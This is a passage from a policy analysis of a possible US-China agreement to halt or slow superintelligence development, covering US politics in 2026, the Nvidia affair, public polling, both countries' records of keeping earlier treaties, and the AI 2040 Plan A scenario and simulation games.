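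That requirement could make the deal last longer. If Congress passed a domestic ban alongside the agreement, a new president who withdrew from the agreement would still have to enforce the ban until Congress repealed it. China's government would have more reason to trust such a law than a president's signature.

The Senate can also change a treaty before approving it. In 1997 it attached 28 conditions to the Chemical Weapons Convention, including a ban on sending samples to foreign laboratories. Senators could similarly exempt military data centres from a halt, and negotiators would then have to renegotiate with China.

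### The new Congress

Republicans lost both the House and the Senate on 3 November 2026, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026). enikos.gr's *Τραμπ στο CBS* puts their losses at over 40 House seats and at least seven Senate seats. They had held 53 Senate seats, so a net loss of seven would leave Democrats and allied independents with 54. A treaty backed by all 54 would still need 13 Republican votes to reach two-thirds.

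An arms treaty can win support from both parties in the Senate. Thirteen Republicans voted for New START, a treaty with Russia, in 2010. But the nuclear test ban treaty failed to win even a simple majority in 1999, when the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48. A deal might have the best chance under a Republican president, because his own party would find it harder to call it weak. In 1972 the Senate approved Richard Nixon's treaty with the Soviet Union on missile defences by 88 votes to two.

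The election gave nobody a clear mandate on AI. Trump blamed the result on the war with Iran and the rise in fuel prices, and in CBS exit polls 44% of voters said they had voted to express opposition to him. According to Sargent (2026), in *Transcript*, some Republicans had tried to show concern about AI before the vote, but Trump's outbursts undercut them.

Democrats will be able to hold hearings. They will also be able to pass laws if they can overcome a Senate filibuster, which usually takes 60 votes, and a presidential veto, which takes two-thirds of both houses. Whether they would use this power to promote a deal with China is far from certain. Sanders and Casar want an international ban, but Sanders' panel with two Chinese scientists in April showed the political risk. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety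 was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

Members of both parties agree more readily on restricting China. Three Republican committee chairmen want four bills on chip controls added to the annual defence bill, according to The Vanguard USA's *House Chairs Set Nov. 13 Deadline for Huang, Nvidia Counsel* (2026). A proposed Senate amendment would require mechanisms to detect diverted chips and ban exports of certain very powerful ones to countries such as China, according to Mollenkamp's *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (2026).

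The tracking measure in that amendment would give inspectors some of the tools they would need under a halt, if China could be persuaded to tolerate them. But a ban written into law would prevent the president from offering chip sales to Beijing without going back to Congress.

### The Nvidia affair

In early November, the New York Times reported that Huang had had an affair with a businesswoman whom US security services suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Other reports identified her as an executive at Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer suspected of diverting chips to China. The Straits Times reported that Huang told employees he had been unfaithful to his wife but gave no details of the relationship. Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that national security or company secrets had been compromised, and China's Foreign Ministry called the spying accusations "groundless".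 Huang had resigned by 12 November.

None of this proves that China influenced American chip policy. IBTimes UK's *Democrats Probe Whether Nvidia's $26M in Contributions to Trump's Projects Influenced Approval* (2026) notes that nothing public shows Huang knew of any intelligence activity. But he had been one of the most prominent opponents of export controls, and Congress reacted quickly. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, said the affair "shines a whole new light" on Huang's position. Senate leaders of both parties backed an inquiry.

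Two Democrats due to chair Congress's tax committees from January, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, are investigating whether Trump approved sales of H200 chips to China because Nvidia had put at least $26 million towards his priorities, including a White House ballroom. Nvidia says its support is independent of any business interests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was also due to face questions about the sales in early December, according to Scripps News' *Nvidia chip sales to China put commerce secretary under Senate scrutiny* (2026).

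The main damage is to any bargain that would give China chips. Republicans can now call such an offer a security risk, and Democrats can call it corrupt. Letting Chinese inspectors into American laboratories would also be harder to defend. The incoming majority is likely to watch Nvidia even more closely, according to *Nvidia could face more scrutiny by new Congress in wake of spy probe* (Hess, 2026).

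The affair has affected the president less. Trump called Huang "an honorable guy" and said he would take Huang to Asia, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen also went ahead.

### Companies and the security establishment

The AI industry is divided, sometimes within one company. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the employees' letter on pacing. Yet OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million for the midterms. Its main backers are Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz. The fund supports "pro-AI" candidates and opposes policies that it says would help China gain AI superiority. Meta started two funds to influence state politics. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI regulation.

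These sums show what the donors want, but not whether the money changed any votes. It could still discourage members of Congress from supporting a halt, since an opponent could spend it accusing them of helping China win. Anthropic's money might not help an agreement with Beijing, because the company wants tighter chip controls as well as a slowdown.

Many people in the security establishment have reasons to oppose a halt. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and contractors such as Palantir have used competition with China to argue for more funding. Intelligence agencies would also have to certify that China was complying, and would take the blame if they were wrong. But some former officials favour talks. Mark Beall, who worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, has argued that Trump is well placed to make an AI deal with China.

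### What American voters want

Americans generally prefer caution on AI, but the surveys don't show that they want an agreement with China. In April and May 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Schmidt, asked 3,128 adults which of two priorities the government should choose. Eighty per cent wanted it to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% wanted AI developed as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Data security is popular in its own right, so some of the 80% may have cared little about the dangers a halt is meant to prevent.

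That autumn, the Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 adults a question closer to whether they would support a halt. Of those surveyed, 64% said that superhuman AI shouldn't be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, so the wording calls for some caution.

Someone who gave the cautious answer in either survey could still oppose an agreement with China, or doubt that China would keep one. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,605 adults in March 2025, 77% had an unfavourable opinion of China. But only 33% called it an enemy, down from 42% a year earlier, while 56% called it a competitor. People can accept a deal with a competitor, and the United States made several deals with the Soviet Union.

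A slightly older poll gives some idea of how Americans respond when a question mentions China. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, asked roughly 1,000 Americans whether they preferred a careful, controlled approach or moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach. Asked what the United States should do with its lead, half wanted to use it to stop any country from building such a system, through safety restrictions and testing requirements, and 23% wanted to build as fast as possible to outpace China.

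Support for caution seems to fall when people have to think about a rival, but support for racing stays low. The two questions differed in more than their mention of China, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Whether China would also stop probably matters more than whether the question mentions China. Voters who back a halt "even if China continues" have to accept the outcome that Bessent warns about, which the condition "if China stops too" removes. A pollster could test this by asking a random half of the sample about each version of the same halt. All these surveys predate the incidents of July 2026.

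## How both countries have kept earlier agreements

An American voter who would back a halt "if China stops too" has to believe that China would really stop, and a Chinese leader has to believe the same of the United States. The two countries' commitments on AI are too new and too vague to test, so the best available evidence is how well each has kept earlier agreements on weapons, trade, hacking and pollution.

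A government can break an agreement in secret, leave it openly, or sign it and never ratify it. Inspectors may catch a secret breach, but they can't stop a government from leaving, and an agreement that never takes effect may have no inspectors. When the United States has failed to keep agreements, it has mostly left them openly, while China has mostly been accused of secret breaches. Both countries signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but neither has ratified it.

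### American exits

In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the 1972 agreement with Moscow that limited missile defences. He wanted to build defences that the treaty didn't allow, to protect against countries such as North Korea. Bush didn't justify the exit by accusing Russia of cheating. The treaty let either side leave if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, so the exit was legal. Russia responded by abandoning START II, a treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads.

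Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's nuclear limits. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles. About a year later, Iran began to exceed the limits. The withdrawal is probably the most worrying of the American exits for Beijing, because China was a party to the deal and Washington later sanctioned Chinese companies for trading in Iranian oil.

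The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and its NATO allies later agreed that Russia had broken the treaty. Russia denied this and complained about American missile-defence launchers in Romania. The two countries never resolved the dispute, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. In November 2020 it also left the Open Skies Treaty, which allows unarmed observation flights over members' territory, because Russia had restricted some flights.

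Three of these four withdrawals came under Trump, and only in the INF case had the other side broken the agreement's central ban. So even if China kept every promise in a halt, the United States could still withdraw after an election.

The ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties all required six months' notice of withdrawal, and the United States gave that notice before leaving each one. Six months' notice might not protect China if a halt had frozen it seven months behind the United States. None of the four agreements required a country to give anything up before leaving, whereas MIRI's draft would require it to give up chips.

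### American reductions

The United States has also destroyed many weapons under inspection. By 1991, it and the Soviet Union had eliminated 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty, with each side's inspectors watching the other. Under New START, the United States and Russia had each cut their deployed long-range nuclear warheads to 1,550 or fewer by February 2018.

The United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in July 2023, and international inspectors verified the destruction, according to the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025). This was 11 years after the convention's final deadline. The delay was public, and local objections to burning nerve agents contributed a lot to it. Chip owners might also need longer than the 120 days that MIRI allows for finding and moving the chips.

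New START shows how a government can respond to a violation without abandoning the agreement. After Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, the United States withheld data and barred Russian inspectors. But the State Department says the United States kept to the treaty's main limits and offered to reverse these steps if Russia complied again.

New START expired in February 2026. The Trump administration declined to keep following it, partly because it left out China's growing arsenal, according to The Washington Times (2026). The United States wants a new agreement that includes China, but China has publicly rejected three-way talks, as AFP's *US says China 'massively expanded' nuclear arsenal* (2026) reports. American officials had made a similar complaint about the INF Treaty, which banned missiles that China was free to build. China broke neither treaty because it was not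 a party to either, but its absence gave the United States a reason to give up both.

### Chinese pledges on hacking, trade and missiles

In September 2015, Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies, or knowingly support others who did. The following June, FireEye, an American security company, reported that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen by about 90% in two years.

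The pledge doesn't fully explain the fall in hacking, which began in mid-2014, before it was made. The United States had just charged five Chinese military officers with hacking, and Xi was reorganising the armed forces. The improvement also didn't last. By late 2018, American officials were saying that China had broken the agreement, and prosecutors had charged two more hackers, whom they linked to China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing denied the accusations. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so China had less goodwill to lose.

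The pledge was hard to police because it allowed ordinary spying. An investigator who found Chinese hackers in an American company's network also had to show that they were stealing for a competitor. A ban on AI research would raise the same problem, since an experiment that makes a model cheaper to run might also help someone train a more powerful one.

The trade deal of January 2020 was much easier to check. China promised to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would at 2017 levels. Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute in Washington, compared the promise with trade figures and found that China had bought 58% of the total it had committed to, and none of the extra $200 billion. The pandemic stopped most travel, Boeing couldn't deliver its grounded 737 MAX, and many economists had thought the targets unrealistic. The Chinese government said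 in a 2025 white paper that it had honoured the deal and that the United States hadn't.

Anyone could see the shortfall growing in published statistics, but that made little difference. The deal let the injured side retaliate, but Washington, which already had tariffs on most Chinese goods, never used that power.

China's record on its missile export pledges is longer and less clear. In 1994 it promised not to export missiles that could carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, and in 2000 it promised not to help other countries develop missiles able to carry nuclear weapons. Sales of complete missiles seem to have largely stopped, but American officials kept accusing Chinese companies of selling missile parts and equipment, especially to Pakistan. The Chinese government usually replied that it enforces its export laws and opposes American sanctions on Chinese companies.

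The U.S. State Department (2023) still included an entry on China's missile commitments in its compliance report for 2023, but the 2025 edition has none. The omission may not mean the problem went away, since the department keeps some findings in classified annexes and imposed sanctions on Chinese suppliers to Pakistan's missile programme as recently as September 2024.

### An American report on Chinese compliance

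In its annual report, the State Department separates violations, where it has concluded that a country broke its obligations, from concerns, where the facts or the law remain uncertain. The 2025 edition lists China under only one treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention. According to The Washington Times (2025), the department reported that China's military continued research on germs and toxins with possible military uses, and used AI in the work. In an earlier edition, the department could not determine whether China was fully meeting its chemical weapons obligations, because drug research can also lead to weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*.

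China rejects the accusations about biological weapons. It often correctly points out that the United States blocked an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001. Without such a system, no neutral body can determine who is right.

The State Department judges its own country as well as a rival, and it found that the United States had met all its arms control obligations in 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised the 2020 report for offering little evidence. A government can have good reasons to hide its sources, but other countries then have to take its word. If American intelligence agencies alone detected a Chinese breach of a halt, Taiwan or South Korea might hesitate to act on their finding.

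### The test ban that neither ratified

The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. It can take effect only after 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of them, including the United States and China, haven't. Even so, the United States hasn't exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, and China carried out the last of its 45 known tests in 1996. The treaty's monitoring network is running and works better than its negotiators expected, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30*.

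Neither country gave up much by stopping nuclear tests. The United States had done more than 1,000 and could maintain its weapons with experiments and computer models. China had less test data, but if it had resumed testing, the United States would have had an excuse to do the same.

On 6 February 2026 an American official, Thomas DiNanno, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had secretly carried out nuclear tests and prepared for some with yields in the hundreds of tons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* says this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory. Later that month his colleague Christopher Yeaw gave what he called newly declassified details of one underground test from 2020, according to Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear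 test* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reports that a seismic station in Kazakhstan had picked up the alleged blast, although some experts had questioned the claim.

The evidence is hard for outsiders to judge. The monitoring network was meant to detect tests of 1,000 tons or more reliably, and a test of a few hundred tons would fall below that. The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* points out that the State Department's compliance report of April 2025 didn't mention Chinese testing. Analysts may have reached their conclusion later, or the finding may have been secret. China's embassy in Washington didn't answer questions about the 2020 event but said that China keeps to its moratorium on testing and urged the United States to do the same, according to Kurdistan24's *U.S. Alleges China Conducted Secret Nuclear Test as Arms-Control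 Pact Expires*.

The treaty allows visits to suspicious sites only once it is in force, so nobody can inspect them yet. By August, Yeaw was arguing that the suspected tests justified American preparations to resume testing on an "equal basis", according to *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (Salem, 2026). A suspicion that nobody can settle may now end three decades of restraint on testing. Inspectors checking a halt on superintelligence would face similar uncertainty, for example over a large building that uses more electricity than its owner can explain.

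### A banned gas from eastern China

The best-documented Chinese breach concerns CFC-11, a gas that destroys the ozone layer and was once used to make insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that every country has ratified, reported production fell almost to zero, and a complete worldwide ban took effect in 2010.

After 2012, the amount of CFC-11 in the air fell only about half as fast as before. The decline should have kept speeding up, because less of the old foam that leaks CFC-11 remains each year. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, calculated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, from about 54,000 in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016. They warned that changes in the upper atmosphere might account for up to half of the increase.

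Two other clues pointed to new production. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by half, which suggested a source in the north. In autumn air samples from Hawaii, CFC-11 levels began to rise and fall with those of industrial gases from eastern Asia. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

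The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, then looked for the producers. It obtained evidence from 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces that they were using CFC-11, and executives described this as common practice in the foam industry, according to its *New EIA report uncovers illegal CFC-11 production and use in China*. The companies did this to save money. Manufacturers told the New York Times that the legal substitute had become scarce and expensive, as cited by Dialogue Earth.

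Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, then measured how much CFC-11 came from eastern China, using monitoring stations downwind in South Korea and Japan. They combined the measurements with weather models to trace each plume of polluted air to its source. Emissions from eastern China were around 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly because of Shandong, Hebei and nearby provinces, as they explained in Dialogue Earth.

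Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues (2021) reviewed the evidence for the treaty's members in *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* and attributed 60% of the global rise to eastern China, give or take 40 percentage points. Nobody has located the rest, because few regions have stations that can trace such emissions. In 2019 global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, about a quarter. Eastern China's emissions were 10,000 tonnes a year lower than in 2014–2017, which accounts for about 60% of the global fall.

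#### How Beijing responded

At a treaty meeting in July 2018, China's delegation called the EIA's claims baseless and said that China's own investigation so far didn't support them. By November, China had changed its position and described its monitoring system as "extremely weak", according to Yang (2024), in *China’s enforcement of international environmental agreements*. It had also inspected 1,172 companies, found products containing CFC-11 at ten of them, and discovered two illegal production sites with 29.9 tonnes of the gas. In a second national campaign in 2019, inspectors carried portable detectors. China also started a hotline that paid informants, and in 2024 it raised the penalties.

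The 29.9 tonnes amount to less than half a percent of one year's extra emissions from eastern China, so inspectors missed most of the illegal trade. Many producers may have shut down out of fear. Some may have stopped before the scandal, since emissions of carbon tetrachloride, a chemical used to make CFC-11, fell in eastern China around 2017. Even so, Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that the episode will delay the recovery of the ozone layer by only about a year globally and up to three years over Antarctica.

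Yang notes that China avoided any formal penalty, partly because it acted quickly and reported often. But its reputation suffered, and when scientists found unexpected emissions of another controlled gas, HFC-23, other countries again suspected China. The Environmental Investigation Agency still doubts that the treaty's institutions are strong enough, and its *EIA Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation* (2025) says that the CFC-11 affair exposed a range of weaknesses in them.

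#### Why a halt would be harder to monitor

CFC-11 from China drifted to South Korea and Japan, where the Chinese government couldn't stop anyone from measuring it. Secret AI training releases no similar tracer into the air, and a government can try to hide a data centre from satellites.

The cheating also went on for about five years before scientists published their findings. That delay was tolerable for the ozone layer but might be too long for a halt on superintelligence, because in the earlier calculation a China that kept its full pace would need only 43 months to get three years' progress past the frozen frontier.

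### Beijing's control over its provinces

The foam makers were breaking Chinese law as well as the treaty, and there is no sign that Beijing told them to. Yang says China had concentrated the production of ozone-depleting chemicals in about 50 companies, which regulators inspect often. But the foam industry consists of many small companies, and inspectors didn't expect a gas that China had phased out years earlier to return. Space Daily's *China to beef up CFC inspections as UN investigates illegal emissions* reports that factory managers told the EIA that inspectors rarely came and that evidence was easy to hide.

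Local government makes this kind of problem worse. Provincial and city officials carry out most national rules, but their careers have long depended heavily on economic growth, so they have reason to protect local employers. During the 2013–2017 national campaign against air pollution, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment. That changed after Beijing sent its own inspection teams.

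This is a serious objection to *A Narrow Path*, which relies on national regulators being politically independent enough to shut down training runs and dissolve companies. Chinese regulators answer to the party and often give way to powerful companies or officials. A city proud of its local AI developer might delay an inspection or accept a false report about the size of a training run. China could then violate a halt even if its leaders meant to keep it.

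The problem may be smaller for frontier AI than it was for foam. Only a few Chinese companies can train the most capable models, and they need huge numbers of chips, so they look more like the 50 chemical producers than the foam workshops. However, this depends on how high the limit is. Beijing could watch the large data centres directly under a high limit, but MIRI's low limit would also cover many small companies and universities.

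China also has regulators that work well without being independent. Its nuclear safety agencies are part of the government and cooperate with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. A halt could copy that arrangement and add inspection teams sent from Beijing. Evasion has also been a problem in the United States. After the country ended most CFC production in 1995, smugglers brought so many CFCs into Miami that officials there ranked them second only to illegal drugs by value.

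Stronger central control would help enforce a halt only if Beijing wanted to comply. In the CFC-11 case, Beijing had little to gain from a few foam companies' savings. If China's leaders decided to build superintelligence in secret, the same control over provinces, companies and informants would help them hide it.

### Comparing the cases

| Agreement | How easily others could see a breach | Cost of complying | Did both sides gain? | Result |
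|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Easily, by satellite | High once Washington wanted defences | Bush thought not | The US left |
| Iran deal | Easily, with inspectors | Limits for Iran, lost pressure for the US | Trump thought not | The US left, then Iran broke the limits |
| INF Treaty | With difficulty for missile tests | Rose as China built similar missiles | For about 25 years | Russia cheated, according to NATO, and the US left |
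| Cyber pledge | With difficulty, because motive mattered | Moderate for China | Until the trade war | Hacking fell, then recovered |
| 2020 trade deal | Easily, in trade statistics | High for China | Doubtful | China missed the targets |
| Missile exports | With difficulty for parts | Lost sales for China | China gained little | Partial compliance |
| Nuclear test ban | Easily for large tests, with difficulty for small ones | Low | Yes | No known large tests since 1996 |
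| Montreal Protocol | Slowly, from the air | Low for Beijing, higher for foam makers | Yes | Companies cheated, then emissions fell |

The agreements that lasted best were easy to keep and useful to both sides. Being able to observe compliance was not enough to preserve the ABM Treaty or the trade deal, because in each case a government no longer thought complying was worthwhile. But it mattered a great deal for CFC-11, where Beijing had little reason to defend the violators once outsiders had exposed them.

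Under a halt, large data centres would be about as easy to monitor as the missile defences limited by the ABM Treaty, but research would be nearly as hard to monitor as the hacking covered by the cyber pledge. Both countries would also have to give up far more than the test ban or the Montreal Protocol required. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, and rich countries paid poorer ones to switch, with China receiving the most. Neither country has a substitute for superintelligence, although both would keep their existing AI. The sacrifice could also grow during the halt. Bush left the ABM Treaty when better technology made missile defences look achievable, and a future president might leave a halt if told that someone had found a safe way to build superintelligence.

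These eight agreements are a small sample, and a different selection could change the impression. Including the Antarctic Treaty would make both countries' records look better. Including the Paris climate agreement, which the United States has left twice, would make the American record look worse, and many governments would cite China's treatment of Hong Kong against Beijing. The sample also can't include violations that nobody has discovered.

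None of the eight concerned a technology that both governments thought might decide which of them would dominate the other. The nearest precedent is the Soviet Union's conduct under the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined in 1975 while secretly running a biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people and lasted into the early 1990s.

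One could conclude from this record that neither country can be trusted to keep a halt. The United States has left agreements that the other side was keeping, and China has abandoned commitments or interpreted them loosely when they became inconvenient. A halt might have to last for decades, and on this view no government should rely for its survival on a partner with either record.

A more hopeful view is that a well-designed agreement can make up for a lack of trust. At the end of the Cold War, Soviet and American inspectors watched the destruction of each other's missiles. Monitoring stations outside China detected illegal emissions that the Chinese government had missed, and the emissions fell within about a year of the first published study of them.

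Both verdicts are partly right. The record does not support a halt based on promises alone, but it does support spending heavily on monitoring that neither government can switch off. Treaty design has worked less well at keeping a government in an agreement it wants to leave, which is the problem MIRI's exit rule is meant to solve. A similar rule in the ABM Treaty would have required the United States to hand over its experimental missile defences before leaving, and Bush would very likely have refused.

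## What scenarios and simulation games suggest

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, proposes another way to hold two countries to an agreement. China puts its new data centres in Canada and the United States puts its own in Mongolia, where the rival could quickly seize them. Neither country could then leave the agreement and keep all the computing power it had built while the agreement lasted.

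The AI Futures Project is an American non-profit known for *AI 2027*, a scenario that ended in human extinction or in a few people gaining permanent control. The announcement of its new scenario, *AI 2040*, calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. *AI 2040* assumes that American leaders make only good decisions, while other governments pursue their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. The scenario is therefore a serious attempt to find terms that a self-interested China might keep, but it offers no evidence that an American president would propose them.

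### How the two countries reach a deal in Plan A

Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) describes a scenario that he partly wrote. In the scenario, AI in the late 2020s is close to improving itself faster than people can follow, and several alarming advances convince Washington that it has lost control of events. Its analysts warn that if it slows only American companies, China will carry on and gain a dangerous advantage. The president therefore proposes joint regulation to Beijing.

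China accepts the deal partly because it also fears disruption and can't rule out a catastrophe, and partly because the deal lets it catch up. Without the deal, it can expect to fall further behind each year, since the United States has better models in 2029 and many more chips. This is the main difference from the missile freeze that the Soviet Union rejected in 1964, which would have locked in an American lead.

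In the scenario, the United States has to give up its lead, which Bessent calls its best defence against dangerous Chinese models. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* also predicts strong opposition from the leading American AI companies. The scenario overcomes both obstacles by assuming a wise president.

### The terms

The agreement unfolds in five steps:

1. Each country declares its data centres. The two governments trace existing chips through sales records, move them to licensed sites and post inspectors at the chip factories.
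2. The whole world stops training new models for a time. Chips can keep running finished models for customers.
3. After long negotiations, training resumes under "Total Research Transparency". Companies publish how they train their models but keep the weights secret.
4. The two governments set a ceiling on how capable models may be and raise it together.
5. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as good as the best human experts. They use it to work out how to make superintelligence safe, which takes until 2040 in the scenario but could take longer.

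American companies would give up their most valuable secrets. China would have to let American auditors into its data centres and chip factories, and both countries would lose the chance of winning the race outright. Neither country has shown any sign of accepting nearly this much.

The project team thinks the monitoring is affordable. In an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. But it would take another year or two to develop.

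The data centres in Canada and Mongolia are meant to address a problem that the agreement would create. Companies would go on building chips during the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed, Kokotajlo thinks the race could resume with ten or even 100 times as much computing power. Under "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese sites in Canada, and China would destroy its chips rather than lose them. China would likewise move to seize the American sites in Mongolia. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) lists another option, kill switches held by the rival.

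This arrangement could make a crisis worse. A government that expected the other to seize its data centres might move first, and its leaders might hesitate to destroy very expensive equipment. Thomas Larsen, another co-author, accepts that building the new data centres makes sense only if both the monitoring and destruction are reliable.

### Why the authors prefer a slowdown to a halt

The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would stop general AI from getting more capable, whereas Plan A would let it improve under supervision after an initial pause. Plan A calls a full stop "Plan S" and expects it to collapse within a decade or so, as many arms treaties have. It favors using that time to get safety research out of better models. It would prefer Plan S if the deal seemed likely to last and more capable AI seemed to do little for safety.

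Secret projects are also less dangerous in a slowdown than under a halt. The authors think the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. If a country had two million chips as powerful as H100s, the untraced 1.5% would be 30,000 chips. Running at 40% of full speed, they could match one of the largest training runs of 2025 in a little over three months. Under a halt that had frozen models at that level, the secret project would soon reach the frontier. Under Plan A, it would have to overtake legal projects with far more chips, and the authors think it would need more than a decade to become a decisive threat.

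A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog describes an argument that cheating on the agreement wouldn't be worth it, because a secret project would have less than a 10% chance of winning. The reader objects that China would gain from signing and cheating even if its secret project failed, because the agreement would still have slowed the United States down. But China would get that benefit by complying too, so the objection better explains why Washington might refuse to sign than why Beijing would cheat.

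A more serious difficulty is that Plan A might not last either. According to Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the plan's own forecast gives a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If a halt collapsed, developers would start again from the models they had when it began. If Plan A collapsed in the late 2030s, they would start from AI as good as the best human experts, which is only two months from superintelligence in the plan's default projection. The case for a slowdown over a halt therefore depends heavily on whether governments would destroy the chips.

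The scenario also does not explain how the two governments would settle disagreements. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls it half a deal, because it describes in detail how each country would monitor the other but has no procedure for deciding what to allow. A ceiling that either government could raise alone would not limit either of them, but if both had to agree, a dispute would leave the ceiling where it was and turn the slowdown into a halt that neither had chosen.

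Friedman mainly objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. Kokotajlo replies in Axios' *First look* that it is worth recommending what would be good "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen". That is a fair defence of publishing the plan, but with it he concedes Friedman's point about what the scenario can prove.

By late July, Kokotajlo had changed his mind about the order of events. He told Rodriguez and Cox that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress depends so much on American progress that an American slowdown would slow China too. If he is right, the analysts in his scenario exaggerate the danger of going first, and the United States could begin a slowdown without China's agreement, though it would need that agreement to make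 the slowdown last.

### A crisis that leaves no time for a treaty

In Plan A, the negotiators work out the details during a long pause, but a president frightened by a sudden advance, or by an attack that nobody ordered, might need options within days. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 lasted 13 days, and President John F. Kennedy managed it with about 15 advisers. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, took roughly three years to negotiate and almost two more to come into force.

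A president in that position would have to rely on existing means of checking, mainly satellites, spies, export records and a few inspectors. The first deal would probably be crude, perhaps a stop of several weeks on the largest training runs, meant mainly to allow time for a better one. The United States would risk little by agreeing to such a stop, since China would need about seven months at full pace to catch up.

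The deal over Cuba was of this kind. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles in return for a public promise from the United States not to invade the island and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey. Fidel Castro refused to admit inspectors, so Soviet crews uncovered the missiles on the decks of their ships for American aircraft to photograph. Nobody can photograph a training run, but a satellite could show that a large data centre had stopped giving off heat, so a first deal might rely on shutting down a few sites completely.

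A rushed deal also needs people who already know each other. Kokotajlo expects an AI agreement to resemble the Second World War alliance between Washington and Moscow more than a treaty signing. Hundreds of officials in that alliance were in constant contact while their governments still spied on each other. The dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 could create some of those contacts, even if no limit on AI follows.

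### Games with players on both sides

In a simulation game, players can reject a deal that a scenario writer would have had them accept. The longest-running example is Intelligence Rising, in which players represent governments and AI companies, choose policies and research priorities, and deal with the consequences. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games that facilitators ran over four years.

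According to the paper's 2024 preprint, players repeatedly reached international agreements, and those agreements repeatedly came under strain. The facilitators regard international cooperation as crucial to avoiding catastrophe in the game. They also found that weak cybersecurity could upset the balance between competitors and that an unexpected crisis could dramatically change the course of a game.

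This pattern fits the assurance game, where a deal holds only while each side expects the other to keep it. The games can't be used to estimate the odds of a real agreement, because their designers decide how dangerous AI is, how quickly it advances and how easily players can check on each other. Westerners have also usually played the Chinese side, so a Chinese defection in a game may reflect only the player's belief that China never keeps its word.

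The games are more useful for finding gaps in a plan. If group after group agrees to stop and then argues over who may inspect whom, real negotiators should probably settle inspections early. Such a game would be more informative if Chinese officials or their advisers played China's side.

### RAND's American cabinet

RAND, an American research organisation, says that players in its "Day After" exercises act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. Nobody plays China, so the players can recommend an agreement with it but cannot negotiate one.

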